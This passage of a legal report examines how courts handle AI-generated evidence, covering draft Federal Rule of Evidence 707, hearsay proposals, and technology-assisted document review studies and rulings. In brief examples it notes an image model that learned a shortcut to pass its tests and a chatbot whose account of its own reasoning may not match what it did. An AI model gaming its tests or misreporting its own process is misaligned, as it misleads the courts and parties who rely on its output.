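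*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) strengthened a defendant's right to confront witnesses when the absent analyst is human. The analyst who tested the suspected drugs had left the laboratory, so prosecutors called a colleague who relied on her notes. The Supreme Court held that an expert who repeats an absent analyst's findings to support his own opinion is offering those findings as true, because they support the opinion only if they are true. According to Furman, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such findings without repeating them to the jury, though most seem to think an expert may not.

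*Smith* does not obviously help a defendant when the absent analyst is a program. A laboratory could even make its evidence easier to admit by replacing an analyst's judgment with an AI system's. Anything a person contributed still counts as that person's statement, such as an email that an AI agent quotes in its report. The confrontation right belongs only to criminal defendants, so it would not help prosecutors challenge the company's ledger report, or help either side in a civil case.

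Andrea Roth, a law professor at UC Berkeley, thinks the law has relied too heavily on cross-examination. In *Machine Testimony*, she objects that courts "shoehorn" machine output into categories that do not fit, treating it as hearsay, physical evidence or part of a human expert's method. A program's output can be wrong for reasons a jury cannot see, just as a witness can lie or misremember, so the opponent needs some way to test it. Her suggestions include access to the machine before trial, rules for how people design and operate it, and a requirement of corroborating evidence. *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* later extended her argument to other sources that nobody can usefully cross-examine, including animals.

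Prosecutors could test the ledger report in two ways. They could run the company's agent on the same ledgers a dozen times and show the jury any run that reached a different conclusion, much as a lawyer confronts a witness with an earlier, inconsistent statement. They could also add fraudulent entries to a copy of the ledgers and check whether the agent finds them. Both tests require access to the same model, tools and instructions, which current law does not guarantee.

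Some AI systems can also answer questions about themselves. In *Matter of Weber*, the New York trust case, the court got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt into Microsoft's chatbot. When asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, the chatbot answered that experts should always verify them. The inconsistent figures were much better evidence about its reliability than that answer, because a chatbot takes no oath and its description of how it reached a figure may not match what it did.

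### Two drafts of Rule 707

Roth also had the original idea for draft Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert. The committee published the draft in August 2025 and held two hearings in January 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted 59 written comments on the draft. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The law firm Baker Botts puts the total at more than 70, which probably includes the 15 comments on a separate proposal published at the same time.

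The committee considered three rewrites in May 2026. One required an expert to establish that the output was reliable, and another also required an expert to testify at trial. Members preferred a more flexible version, which differs from the published text in several ways:

| | Published text, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
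| When it applies | When Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a witness | The same |
| Test | Refers the judge to Rule 702(a)–(d) | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Burden | The court may admit the evidence only if it meets the test | The proponent must establish that it does |
| Expert | Not mentioned as a requirement | Ordinarily needed, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
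| Notice to the other side | Left to the committee's note | Required by the rule |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge can accept without proof |
| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 federal statute on AI |

Both versions apply only when a person would need expertise to reach the same conclusion. A dashcam video is outside the rule because it only records what happened, and software that copies a phone's contents would be outside it too. An AI tool that uses those contents to identify the owner's key contacts would be covered, because that conclusion would otherwise take an analyst. Roth told the committee that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702.

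The redraft's change from machines to AI addresses the complaint that the published text might cover emails, but it could exclude ordinary software that does analytical work. Horizon, the British accounting system, used conventional programming to calculate shortfalls. The published text could arguably have covered a shortfall figure, but under the redraft a court would first have to decide whether Horizon was AI. Roth had wanted the rule to cover any sufficiently analytical conclusion from an algorithm, whether or not the algorithm used machine learning.

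The redraft also omits the phrase "more likely than not" from the four requirements it copies from Rule 702, although the committee's note assumes that standard. Many judges overlooked the same standard in Rule 702 until the 2023 amendment wrote it in. The committee's proposed change to Rule 104(a) would correct the omission if it takes effect.

Even under the redraft, the jury might never hear from an expert. Roth read the requirement to "provide" an expert as allowing a written statement to the judge. In response, the committee suggests instructing jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. An earlier version of the instruction, tentatively approved in November 2025, also told jurors not to assume the output was unreliable, but the redraft omits that warning.

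### What a judge would consider

The committee's published note listed two things that a judge should usually consider, and the redraft lists five. The three additions came from the public comments. Roth suggested two of them, and the third, on records, is almost word for word from a lawyer named Robert Thies.

The judge would start with the inputs, including whether the training data is representative enough to give accurate results for the people involved in the case. This suits facial recognition, where a system trained mostly on one group may do badly on others. It suits the ledger agent less well, because a company that rents a general-purpose language model usually cannot say much about what its developer trained it on. The company can say whether the agent received all the relevant ledgers, which is a more practical question. The redraft drops the published note's advice that judges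 focus on the information entered into the system when deciding whether there was enough data. Dropping it seems a mistake for general-purpose models.

The next question is whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. In one of the DNA cases, a court excluded a STRmix result because the sample may have had more contributors than the validation covered. Similarly, tests of the ledger agent on small retailers' books would be weak evidence of how well it performs on a bank's.

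Third, the judge would ask which records the system saves, which ones it deletes, and whether its results can be "reproduced or audited". Because of the "or", a language model that words its report differently on every run could still satisfy this part of the note if its log let an accountant trace each finding to an entry. A secret program that always gives the same answer could also satisfy it, although an outsider would learn much less from repeating its result.

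This is the closest that federal rulemakers have come to asking for an audit trail, but it is weak because it appears in a note as one consideration among several, and a judge could admit output that was neither reproducible nor auditable. Joseph Zaki, another lawyer who commented, proposed stronger language. It would have had judges consider whether the proponent had tamper-evident records that could reveal missing or altered inputs, and could identify the model version that produced the output. If not, a judge might conclude that nobody could properly evaluate the output's reliability. The committee did not include that language.

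The next consideration in the redraft's note is whether the system has been independently evaluated and whether the opponent and outside researchers can get access to it, for example through research licenses that are available in practice. In *Anderson*, the court left the founder's role in TrueAllele's validation studies to cross-examination. The note would give a judge a reason to consider that role when deciding admissibility, at least if the prosecution offered the result without an expert.

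Finally, the judge would ask whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have to disclose. A forensic accountant would have to disclose the reasons for each opinion and the data considered. The equivalent for the ledger agent would presumably include its instructions and the entries it examined. If later courts follow the Connecticut ruling in Shell's case, it would also include the prompts that narrowed down the documents.

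### When nobody can explain the result

The committee's note separately addresses a problem raised by large language models. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The note attributes the lack of an explanation to machines that have learned to program themselves, which is a little misleading because a developer's training process produces the model.

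The proponent can still overcome the problem by showing how the system was trained and using validation studies to establish a low error rate. The redraft requires an expert to explain the training, which leaves very little room for the exception that allows proof without one. A party relying on a language model would almost always be offering something nobody can fully explain, so it would need the expert.

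Scholars disagree about whether validation should be enough. The law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue, in a 2024 article excerpted by the committee's reporter, that *Daubert* requires courts to assess the method and not just the results. They say that admitting a neural network's conclusion means accepting the result without confirming that it has a scientific basis. In another article in the same materials, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney quote the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has safely completed 100 flights and been well maintained but has no guaranteed explanation.

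Most people would board the second aircraft, and *Daubert* lists testing and error rates among its factors. So Jurs and DeVito seem to go too far if they mean that no amount of testing could be enough. But their example of an image system shows how tests can mislead. The system seemed to have learned to recognize horses, but it was really detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. It would score very well on any test that used pictures from the same source.

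The ledger agent could take a similar shortcut. If every planted fraud in the test books were a late-night entry, an agent that flagged only late-night entries would get a perfect score but then miss an executive who falsified sales at noon. When a process can't be explained, validation can make up for that only if the tests would expose shortcuts like this one.

An error rate also cannot show whether the system was wrong on this occasion, but a good audit trail sometimes can. If the trail shows that the agent never opened the December ledger, an accountant can, without knowing anything about the model's internal numbers, reject its conclusion that the December accounts had no irregularities.

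### The case against the rule

Many opponents thought "machine-generated evidence" was far too broad. One lawyer complained that it would cover everything from pocket watches to taillights. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, replied repeatedly that the rule applies only to output equivalent to expert testimony, which would exclude these examples. He was right about the text, but so many lawyers misread it that the wording needed revision. The redraft fixes most of this problem. The Justice Department still worries about common tools that combine AI with other technology, and about a definition of AI that differs from its own.

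The department also considers the rule redundant. Its representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that trial judges can already insist on an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Rule 611 doesn't require judges to do so, however, and it provides no test of reliability. Capra told those who would rely on authentication that it has a lower standard of proof and doesn't address reliability.

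The objection that the rule is premature is harder to answer. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no example of anyone offering generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The federal magistrate judges' association wanted to wait and see what problems arose. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described prosecutors using police officers who don't know how a tool works but testify that they operated it as they were trained to. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI analysis offered without an expert.

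Capra's own recent examples do not prove much. The AirTag was a tracking device and did no AI analysis. In the New York case about encrypted messages, the court excluded the evidence under the existing rules. In the third case, *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued after St. Louis police arrested and jailed him largely because of a wrong facial recognition match. That harm was serious, but it happened before any trial, so a rule about trial evidence would not have prevented the arrest.

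Published opinions probably undercount the problem, though, because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas. The defenders' account therefore deserves some weight, even without case names. It is better support for having a rule ready than for the claim that unreliable AI output is deciding many trials.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, argued that the rule's published text would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence. In its view, a non-expert with a computer's answer should face a higher standard than an expert, because the expert can be cross-examined. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents the interests of corporate defendants, wanted a presumption that machine opinions be admitted only through an expert.

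Roth answered that parties can already offer machine output without an expert, so the rule would add an obstacle where none exists now. Roth is right about the law. But a lawyer who had never thought of offering a chatbot's analysis alone might well read the published text as an invitation to try, so the new presumption in favor of an expert is a reasonable response.

The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association wanted to always require an expert. The ACLU's best point was that the alternative evidence, a tool's documentation, often comes from the company that sells the tool to the police, and neither the judge nor the defense can question a document. Capra preferred to leave some flexibility because he expected technical ways of checking AI output to improve.

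Other critics wanted separate standards for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that an AI system's reliability depends on factors such as the quality of its training data, which Rule 702 does not mention. Capra replied that a separate standard would have strange results, because the same program would face one test if an expert relied on it and a different one if no expert did. His argument is persuasive, especially as judges have already used Rule 702 to exclude experts who could not explain their AI tools. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, for example, a Delaware federal court rejected a damages expert who could not say how one tool had scored the importance of patents.

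Jeffrey Fazio, a software developer building a platform meant to produce verifiable output, told the committee that the rule would reward vendors who invest in verification. This is a prediction about the market, and he would benefit if it came true.

### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt would fill the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to cover statements by artificial intelligence, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary of his forthcoming article. A witness could no longer simply repeat what an AI "told" them, but a court could still admit the output if it satisfied the existing hearsay framework, which includes many exceptions. Bellin thinks that framework is surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad.

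The proposal works well in the simplest cases. If an officer tried to testify that ChatGPT had named the culprit, defense counsel would object that this was hearsay, and the judge could exclude the testimony in seconds without a hearing on language models. Lawyers already know how to make this objection, whereas a Rule 707 hearing might require expensive experts on both sides.

The ledger report would probably be inadmissible too. The hearsay exception for business records is a poor fit for a report that a company commissions for its own defense. The residual exception, which covers trustworthy statements that fit no other category, also requires that the statement be more probative than anything else the party could reasonably obtain, and the company could obtain testimony from a forensic accountant. Bellin's approach would therefore push the company toward calling one, as the redraft of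 Rule 707 usually would.

Output from systems that a business uses every day is harder to handle. According to Pace University's advocacy blog, hearsay exceptions get their reliability from human nature and behavior. Courts admit an excited remark, for instance, because a startled person has had no time to invent a story, and that reasoning doesn't apply to software. The business records exception likewise depends on someone with knowledge having supplied the information. Courts would have to rewrite or stretch these exceptions to cover AI.

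If courts stretched the business records exception, they could admit too much evidence. Under the current exception, once the proponent shows that it made the record routinely, the opponent has to show that the record is untrustworthy. A bank's AI system might flag customers for fraud thousands of times a day, and the bank could offer one of those flags as a routine record without proving that the system was accurate. The customer would then have to find the fault, much like the subpostmasters who could not see Horizon's error log.

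Bellin's rule would also have to define AI, a task that has troubled the committee. The rule seems better suited to keeping out casual chatbot evidence than to testing established systems. A legislature could adopt it alongside a reliability rule, but a party would then have to satisfy both.

Scholars are considering similar questions under English law, which also defines a hearsay statement as one made by a person. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) describes an article on applying England's hearsay statute to chatbots' opinions and the possible lessons for Chinese evidence law.

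### Where the rules stand

The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the redraft for another round of comments. It first wanted to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers at its fall meeting. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the question for that meeting was whether draft Rule 707 and draft Rule 901(c) (the deepfake proposal) were necessary at all.

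The committee does not appear to have decided to go forward at its October meeting. Law360 reported that officials were moving toward shelving the project, which suggests that the skeptics are winning, and Bellin's abstract says the published rule did not survive public comment. The committee has not formally rejected the redraft, so it could still return. Furman noted in May that a deepfake rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. On the same schedule, a version of Rule 707 published in summer 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

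States often copy the federal evidence rules, so the delay affects them too. Bellin reports that the states have been unable to agree on a solution of their own. One New York bill, described in Law360's *NY Bill Proposes New Admissibility Rules For AI Evidence*, would have required independent, admissible evidence to "substantially" support any new information or conclusion that an AI system generated. Corroboration is a sensible safeguard against invented facts, but it is less helpful for a system like TrueAllele, which prosecutors use because human analysts could not interpret the sample.

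Ontario is closer to acting. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent draft rules to the attorney general. Under the draft, a court could require a party offering evidence it acknowledges is AI-generated to identify the system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and the proof that it is valid and reliable. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, expected revised text in November 2026.

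The wording of a prompt can affect the output. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. The second question is likely to get a harsher answer. Because prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, the Ontario draft gives the other side no automatic right to see them. A party could keep its prompts private, but the judge could then refuse to admit the output.

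## Technology-assisted review: how software searches are validated

The oldest use of AI in litigation is choosing which documents to hand over in discovery. Since 2012, American judges have let parties leave much of this work to software, even though the lawyers who use it usually cannot explain how it scores documents. Judges have accepted it largely because anyone can test the result by reading a random sample of the documents the software left out.

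### How a review works

A review with trained software usually goes like this:

1. The party collects documents from the relevant people and systems and removes duplicates. It may also drop documents that contain none of a list of search terms.
2. Lawyers read some of the documents and label each one relevant or not relevant.
3. The software learns which words and other features separate the two groups, and gives every remaining document a score.
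4. Lawyers read down the ranking from the top, or the party accepts everything above a cutoff.
5. They stop when further reading turns up too few relevant documents to justify the cost.
6. Somebody reads a random sample of the documents left out and counts the relevant ones.

Early products trained once, on a starting batch of documents that lawyers had labeled, called a seed set, and then scored the whole collection. In continuous active learning, the software retrains as lawyers label more documents, so the ranking keeps improving during the review. Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, compared the two approaches in a 2014 experiment. According to a summary by the e-discovery writer John Tredennick, continuous learning was far more effective.

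A language model needs no labeled examples. Lawyers write a prompt that describes what counts as relevant, and the model reads each document and assigns it to a category. They test the prompt on a sample, revise it to correct the model's errors, and run it on everything else. *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, notes that the older software puts documents in front of a lawyer who decides whether they are relevant, while a language model can replace that lawyer as the first reader.

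### Recall, precision and elusion

Three measures describe how well a review worked:

- **Recall** = relevant documents produced ÷ all relevant documents in the collection
- **Precision** = relevant documents produced ÷ all documents produced
- **Elusion** = relevant documents left out ÷ all documents left out

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents and produces 80,000, of which 60,000 are relevant. Its precision is 60,000 ÷ 80,000, or 75%. To estimate recall, it also needs to know how many of the other 920,000 are relevant. A lawyer reads a random sample of 2,300 of them and finds 50 relevant ones, so elusion is 50 ÷ 2,300, or about 2.2%. If the same share of all 920,000 is relevant, the company missed about 20,000 relevant documents. Its estimated recall is therefore 60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 20,000), which also happens to be 75%.

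Each relevant document in the sample represents 400 in the pile, so chance can noticeably affect the estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the company missed between about 14,500 and 25,500 relevant documents, and its recall was roughly 70% to 80%. A sample four times as large would halve the width of that range. But the range accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If the lawyer who read the sample defined relevance too narrowly, the true recall could be well below 70%.

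Elusion can be misleading on its own. In this example, the company missed a quarter of the relevant documents, but its elusion rate was only 2.2%. If only 20,000 of the million documents had been relevant, a company that produced nothing would have had an elusion rate of 2%.

### The experiments that persuaded courts

Lawyers used to assume that keyword searches found most of what they needed. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested that assumption on just under 40,000 documents that a company's lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. Two of the lawyers made 51 requests for information, and experienced paralegals turned them into searches on an IBM system. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and work on each request ended only when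 the lawyer confirmed in writing that he or she was satisfied.

On the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, average recall was 20%. True recall was probably lower, because they looked for missed documents only in the parts of the database where they expected to find many. Average precision was 79%. The lawyers saw only the documents that the searches retrieved, and most of those were relevant, which helps explain why they were so confident.

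Salton (1986), a computer scientist who worked on text retrieval, disputed the conclusion that such systems could not do better. He argued that the searchers could have raised recall by broadening their searches and accepting more irrelevant documents. That may be true, but the lawyers thought they had already found more than 75% of the relevant documents, so they had no reason to ask for broader searches. They would have needed to sample the remaining documents to learn that they had not.

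*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared software with the natural alternative of having people read everything. It used data from a 2009 exercise run by NIST, for which lawyers had written a mock complaint and seven requests for documents. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. The paper examined five of the requests. A team from the University of Waterloo in Canada had handled four, and H5, a San Francisco search company, the other.

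Law students and professional reviewers had separately labeled samples of about 7,000 documents for each request. Grossman and Cormack used those labels to estimate how well the same reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| Average over five requests | Software-assisted teams | Manual review (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of the collection that people had to read | 1.9% | 100% |

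The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the teams found at least as many of the relevant documents while reading about a fiftieth of the collection.

Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged that about 65% were plain mistakes, 31% were cases where the reviewer had misread the definition of relevance, and only 4% were debatable. One of the plain mistakes was an email that mentioned "shredding 'till 11am", which a reviewer had marked as irrelevant to a request about destroying documents.

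The study has several weaknesses, some of which Grossman and Cormack acknowledge. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. Of the eleven teams in the exercise, the study used the two that seemed most likely to show an advantage for software. The teams could also appeal labels to a senior lawyer, whose decision was then treated as the correct answer, so they helped decide which labels were reviewed again. Grossman and Cormack reply that the few mistakes the teams failed to appeal counted in the manual reviewers' favor.

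The results also came from skilled people working with software. Somebody read every document that Waterloo produced, and H5 wrote many very precise searches. On a request about football and gambling, the professional reviewers did as well as Waterloo. The study is good evidence that software-assisted review can beat manual review, but it does not show that an ordinary law firm with an ordinary product will get the same result.

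### The first approvals

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* was a sex-discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations firm, MSL, which had about three million emails to search. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, approved MSL's use of trained software for the search, apparently the first time a court had done so (Peck, 2012). He wrote that the aim was higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the case. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, records that he cited their study on this point.

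MSL planned to train the software in rounds and then check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected. MSL had also wanted to stop at the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, but Peck refused to approve that cutoff before anyone knew what it would leave out.

The plaintiffs complained in *Plaintiff Objections* (2012) that Peck had never required formal evidence that the method was reliable. Peck had held that Rule 702 did not apply to a search for documents. The district judge upheld Peck's orders in April 2012.

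Three years later, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*, called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use such software if it wants to. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a former city employee suing for discrimination asked Peck to make the city use the software instead of keyword searches. Peck thought the software would generally be the better tool, but he refused because the party that has to produce documents may choose its own method as long as it is reasonable.

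England followed in 2016 with *Pyrrho v MWB*, a business dispute with more than three million documents to review. Master Matthews approved the software after both sides agreed to it. He found no evidence that it would be less accurate than manual review, and it would cost far less. Generative AI has been adopted more slowly in England. Maria Shahid reports in the Law Gazette that a lack of guidance has held it back, and that a working group has been consulting on changes to the practice direction on disclosure, the English equivalent of discovery.

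### Why courts accepted software they could not explain

A person can estimate how many relevant emails the software missed by reading a sample of a few thousand documents. The judge does not need to know why the software gave an email a low score. Only the omissions need this special test, because the lawyers can read the emails the software selects and see for themselves if any are useless. Forensic DNA software is harder to check because no one can know the true likelihood ratio for a mixture.

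In the early cases, the opponent often saw much of the process too. MSL had offered to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents it used for training. Peck wrote, in a passage quoted in a Mondaq article, that such openness reduced fears about the "so-called 'black box'" and recommended that lawyers in future cases at least discuss it.

Whether a court can require that openness is still in dispute. Requesting parties argue that the software copies its trainers' judgments, so one narrow reading of a request can affect how it treats a million documents. Producing parties answer that a training set contains mostly irrelevant documents, which the other side would normally have no right to see, and that the choice of examples may reveal their lawyers' thinking.

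Peck left the question open in *Rio Tinto* because the parties had agreed on disclosure, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues* (2015). But he had become less insistent on disclosure. He noted that the starting examples matter much less when the software keeps learning, and that a requesting party can protect itself in other ways, such as with an estimate of recall at the end of the review.

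An estimate of recall is a good substitute only if the person who labels the sample judges relevance correctly. If MSL's lawyers had wrongly treated complaints about pay as irrelevant, they would have trained the software to reject those complaints and then marked them irrelevant in the final sample too, so the estimated recall would have looked excellent. Showing the opponent the sample, including the documents marked irrelevant, would expose that mistake without revealing anything about the training.

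With language models, one of the main objections to disclosure disappears, because a prompt contains no irrelevant documents. But a prompt may state the lawyers' view of the case in plain English, which strengthens the objection that disclosure would reveal their thinking. The Connecticut ruling in Shell's case does not settle whether a party must disclose such prompts, because an expert has to reveal the basis for an opinion and a party that is only producing documents does not.

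### Language models on the same task

The most detailed recent test comes from Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave, who reported in June 2026 on two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one review, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity. In the other, 24 people reviewed documents in the order chosen by Relativity's older, trained software. An expert who did not know either result labeled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

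| | aiR | Reviewers with the older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% range) | 87.7% (78–94%) | 64.4% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| People's time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

In *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's own blog, Keeling says the firm deliberately chose a difficult set of documents. A document counted as relevant only if it showed that someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored the rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances.

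*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzes the data and argues that the headline result compares two different tasks. Reviewers made the final decision in the review that used the older software, while aiR made it in the other. If reviewers had made the final decision in both, recall would have been 64% with the older software and 59.5% with aiR. If the software had made it in both, recall would have been 97% with the older software and 88% with aiR.

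The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the older software had sent reviewers 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection. Judging from its precision, aiR selected only about 22% of the collection to reach 88%.

A third method supports Cormack and Grossman's case better. They trained a version of continuous active learning on only 2,000 of the reviewers' labels, and it performed about as well as aiR. Once the documents had been prepared, it ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. It also let the user choose any balance between recall and precision, while aiR's categories offered only two workable cutoffs. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they have a stake in the comparison. They also acknowledge that a single case with a single set of prompts isn't conclusive. Redgrave has kept the prompts confidential, so nobody else can rerun the aiR part of the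 test.

Two other tests are less informative. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared aiR with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's old case and reported 89% recall and 85% precision. Results were more mixed when aiR sorted documents by legal issue. The e-discovery vendor DecoverAI tested nine language models on 100 documents in June 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports that the most expensive model ranked second to last, though with so few documents a handful of decisions could have changed the order.

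Together, these results suggest that a language model can do this job about as well as good trained software, with far less human labor than a conventional review. They do not show that it finds documents the best older methods would miss.

### Checking the reviewers as well as the software

The Redgrave reviewers' own quality check reported that they had found 100% of the relevant documents, when the true figure was about 64%. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron calls this the result to remember. The standard check samples the documents that were set aside, so it cannot detect relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. Those rejections were the main problem, because the older software had given the reviewers nearly all the relevant documents and they rejected about a third of them.

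A better check already existed. The *Broiler Chicken* litigation in Chicago is a group of suits accusing chicken producers of fixing prices. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, issued a protocol for searching documents that he had worked out with Grossman, the court's special master. It required each producing party that used trained software to draw a final sample of about 3,000 documents:

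- 500 that reviewers had marked relevant
- 500 that reviewers had read and rejected
- 2,000 that the software had excluded, so that nobody had read them

A lawyer who knew the subject then had to label all the documents without knowing which group each came from. Based on the Redgrave figures, a random sample of 500 documents that reviewers rejected would have contained about 18 relevant ones, enough to show that something was wrong.

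The protocol treated recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure could be acceptable and a higher one inadequate, depending on what the review had missed. This is sensible because recall counts every document equally. A review could find 80% of the relevant emails and still miss the most important one, in which two executives agree on a price.

The *Broiler Chicken* protocol also required a similar sample from parties that used no software, which was unusual. For decades lawyers had produced documents after a manual review without anyone asking what recall it achieved. Peck had warned in *Rio Tinto* that holding software to a higher standard than people would discourage parties from using it.

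The evidence on human reviewers supports him. Grossman and Cormack describe a study in which two professional teams read the same 5,000 documents from the government's review of the Verizon-MCI merger. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. According to the e-discovery company CloudNine, the information scientist William Webber found that trained reviewers were no more accurate than two high school students with no legal training.

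There is some reason to be stricter with software. One bad prompt can exclude the same kind of document every time it appears, whereas 24 tired reviewers will make different mistakes and will probably find some copies of, or replies to, a document that one of them missed. But people can also make the same mistake if their instructions define relevance badly. It is better to test every large review in the same way, whether people or software made the decisions.

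In June 2025 a federal judge in California moved in that direction by letting Uber check samples of the social media posts that plaintiffs' lawyers had sorted in suits over sexual assaults. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* notes that the court acknowledged the traditional practice of letting the producing party decide what is relevant.

### Orders and agreements on generative AI

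Early in 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. A ruling that summer, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, came close to doing so. LinkedIn had used 25 search strings to narrow its documents and then let aiR make the final decisions, with lawyers checking samples from each category.

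The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of aiR itself, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). They wanted LinkedIn to run it on every document instead of using search strings first. They also wanted the elusion estimate, the error rates and the number of human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all these requests.

Beeler treated aiR as technology-assisted review. The parties' agreement on electronic documents required LinkedIn to disclose whether it would use such software to filter documents, and LinkedIn had made that disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) found nothing in the opinion to suggest a stricter disclosure duty for generative AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* reports that Peck, a retired judge now at DLA Piper, has called Beeler's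 order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. The order does not bind other courts, and it is weak authority that aiR is accurate enough, because nobody contested the tool's use.

Its reasoning on the measurements is more troubling, because Beeler would not order LinkedIn to disclose them unless the plaintiffs could point to a specific deficiency in its production. The plaintiffs therefore had to show a problem before they could see the elusion estimate, which is one of the best ways to find one. The British subpostmasters faced a much harsher version of this difficulty with Horizon's error log. The LinkedIn plaintiffs could at least look for gaps in what they had received, such as a reply whose original email was missing, and they had signed an agreement that did not require disclosure of the figures.

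Parties can agree to more, as they did in *James v. Cerebras*, a suit against the AI chip company Cerebras in the same federal district. The two sides negotiated rules specifically for generative AI, which a judge adopted in July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the rules cover logs of successive prompt versions, a sample of the excluded documents at a 95% confidence level, and a maximum elusion rate of 3%. Parties that want such terms need to negotiate them, as Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) points out.

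The prompt logs help the requesting side because they show what the lawyers told the model to look for and how they changed those instructions. The 3% limit is weaker than it sounds. In the earlier example, it would let the company miss 27,600 of the 920,000 documents it left out, which would put recall at about 68%. If fewer than 3% of the documents in a collection were relevant, the company could meet the limit without producing any. A minimum for recall would be a better safeguard.

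### When there is no yes or no to check

All of these tests depend on a question with a yes-or-no answer. Cameron notes that the tools that label documents can also write summaries and chronologies, which have no answer key to score them against. He is also wary of the explanations that language models give for their labels. In the Redgrave study, the expert read aiR's reasons for 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, then reclassified ten as relevant and six as borderline. He may have been correcting his own mistakes, or he may have abandoned correct answers because aiR's reasoning was fluent. The study had no second expert to determine which, and nobody tested whether aiR's reasoning would also have led him to change his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

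The AI agent that examined the company's ledgers could do both kinds of work. If the company's lawyers used it only to choose which ledgers and emails to hand over, prosecutors could ask for a random sample of the rest and estimate how much it had missed. Its conclusion that no fraud occurred is much harder to test this way. An accountant could check a random sample of the entries the agent had not flagged, but a fraud may involve very few entries. If 20 of a million entries were false and the agent had missed them all, a random sample of 2,300 would have about a 95% chance of containing none of them.

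## What it means to reproduce an AI output

Since a random sample of entries would probably miss a small fraud, prosecutors might prefer to run the company's agent again and see whether it still finds nothing. The redraft of Rule 707 in Furman's report would have judges consider whether output can be "reproduced or audited", but it does not define reproduction. A court could be asking for any of four things:

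- an identical output, where the same system produces the same report word for word
- a stable conclusion, where the wording changes from run to run but the finding does not
- independent agreement, where a different system or a human accountant reaches the same finding
- a direct check, where somebody confirms the result without running any AI again

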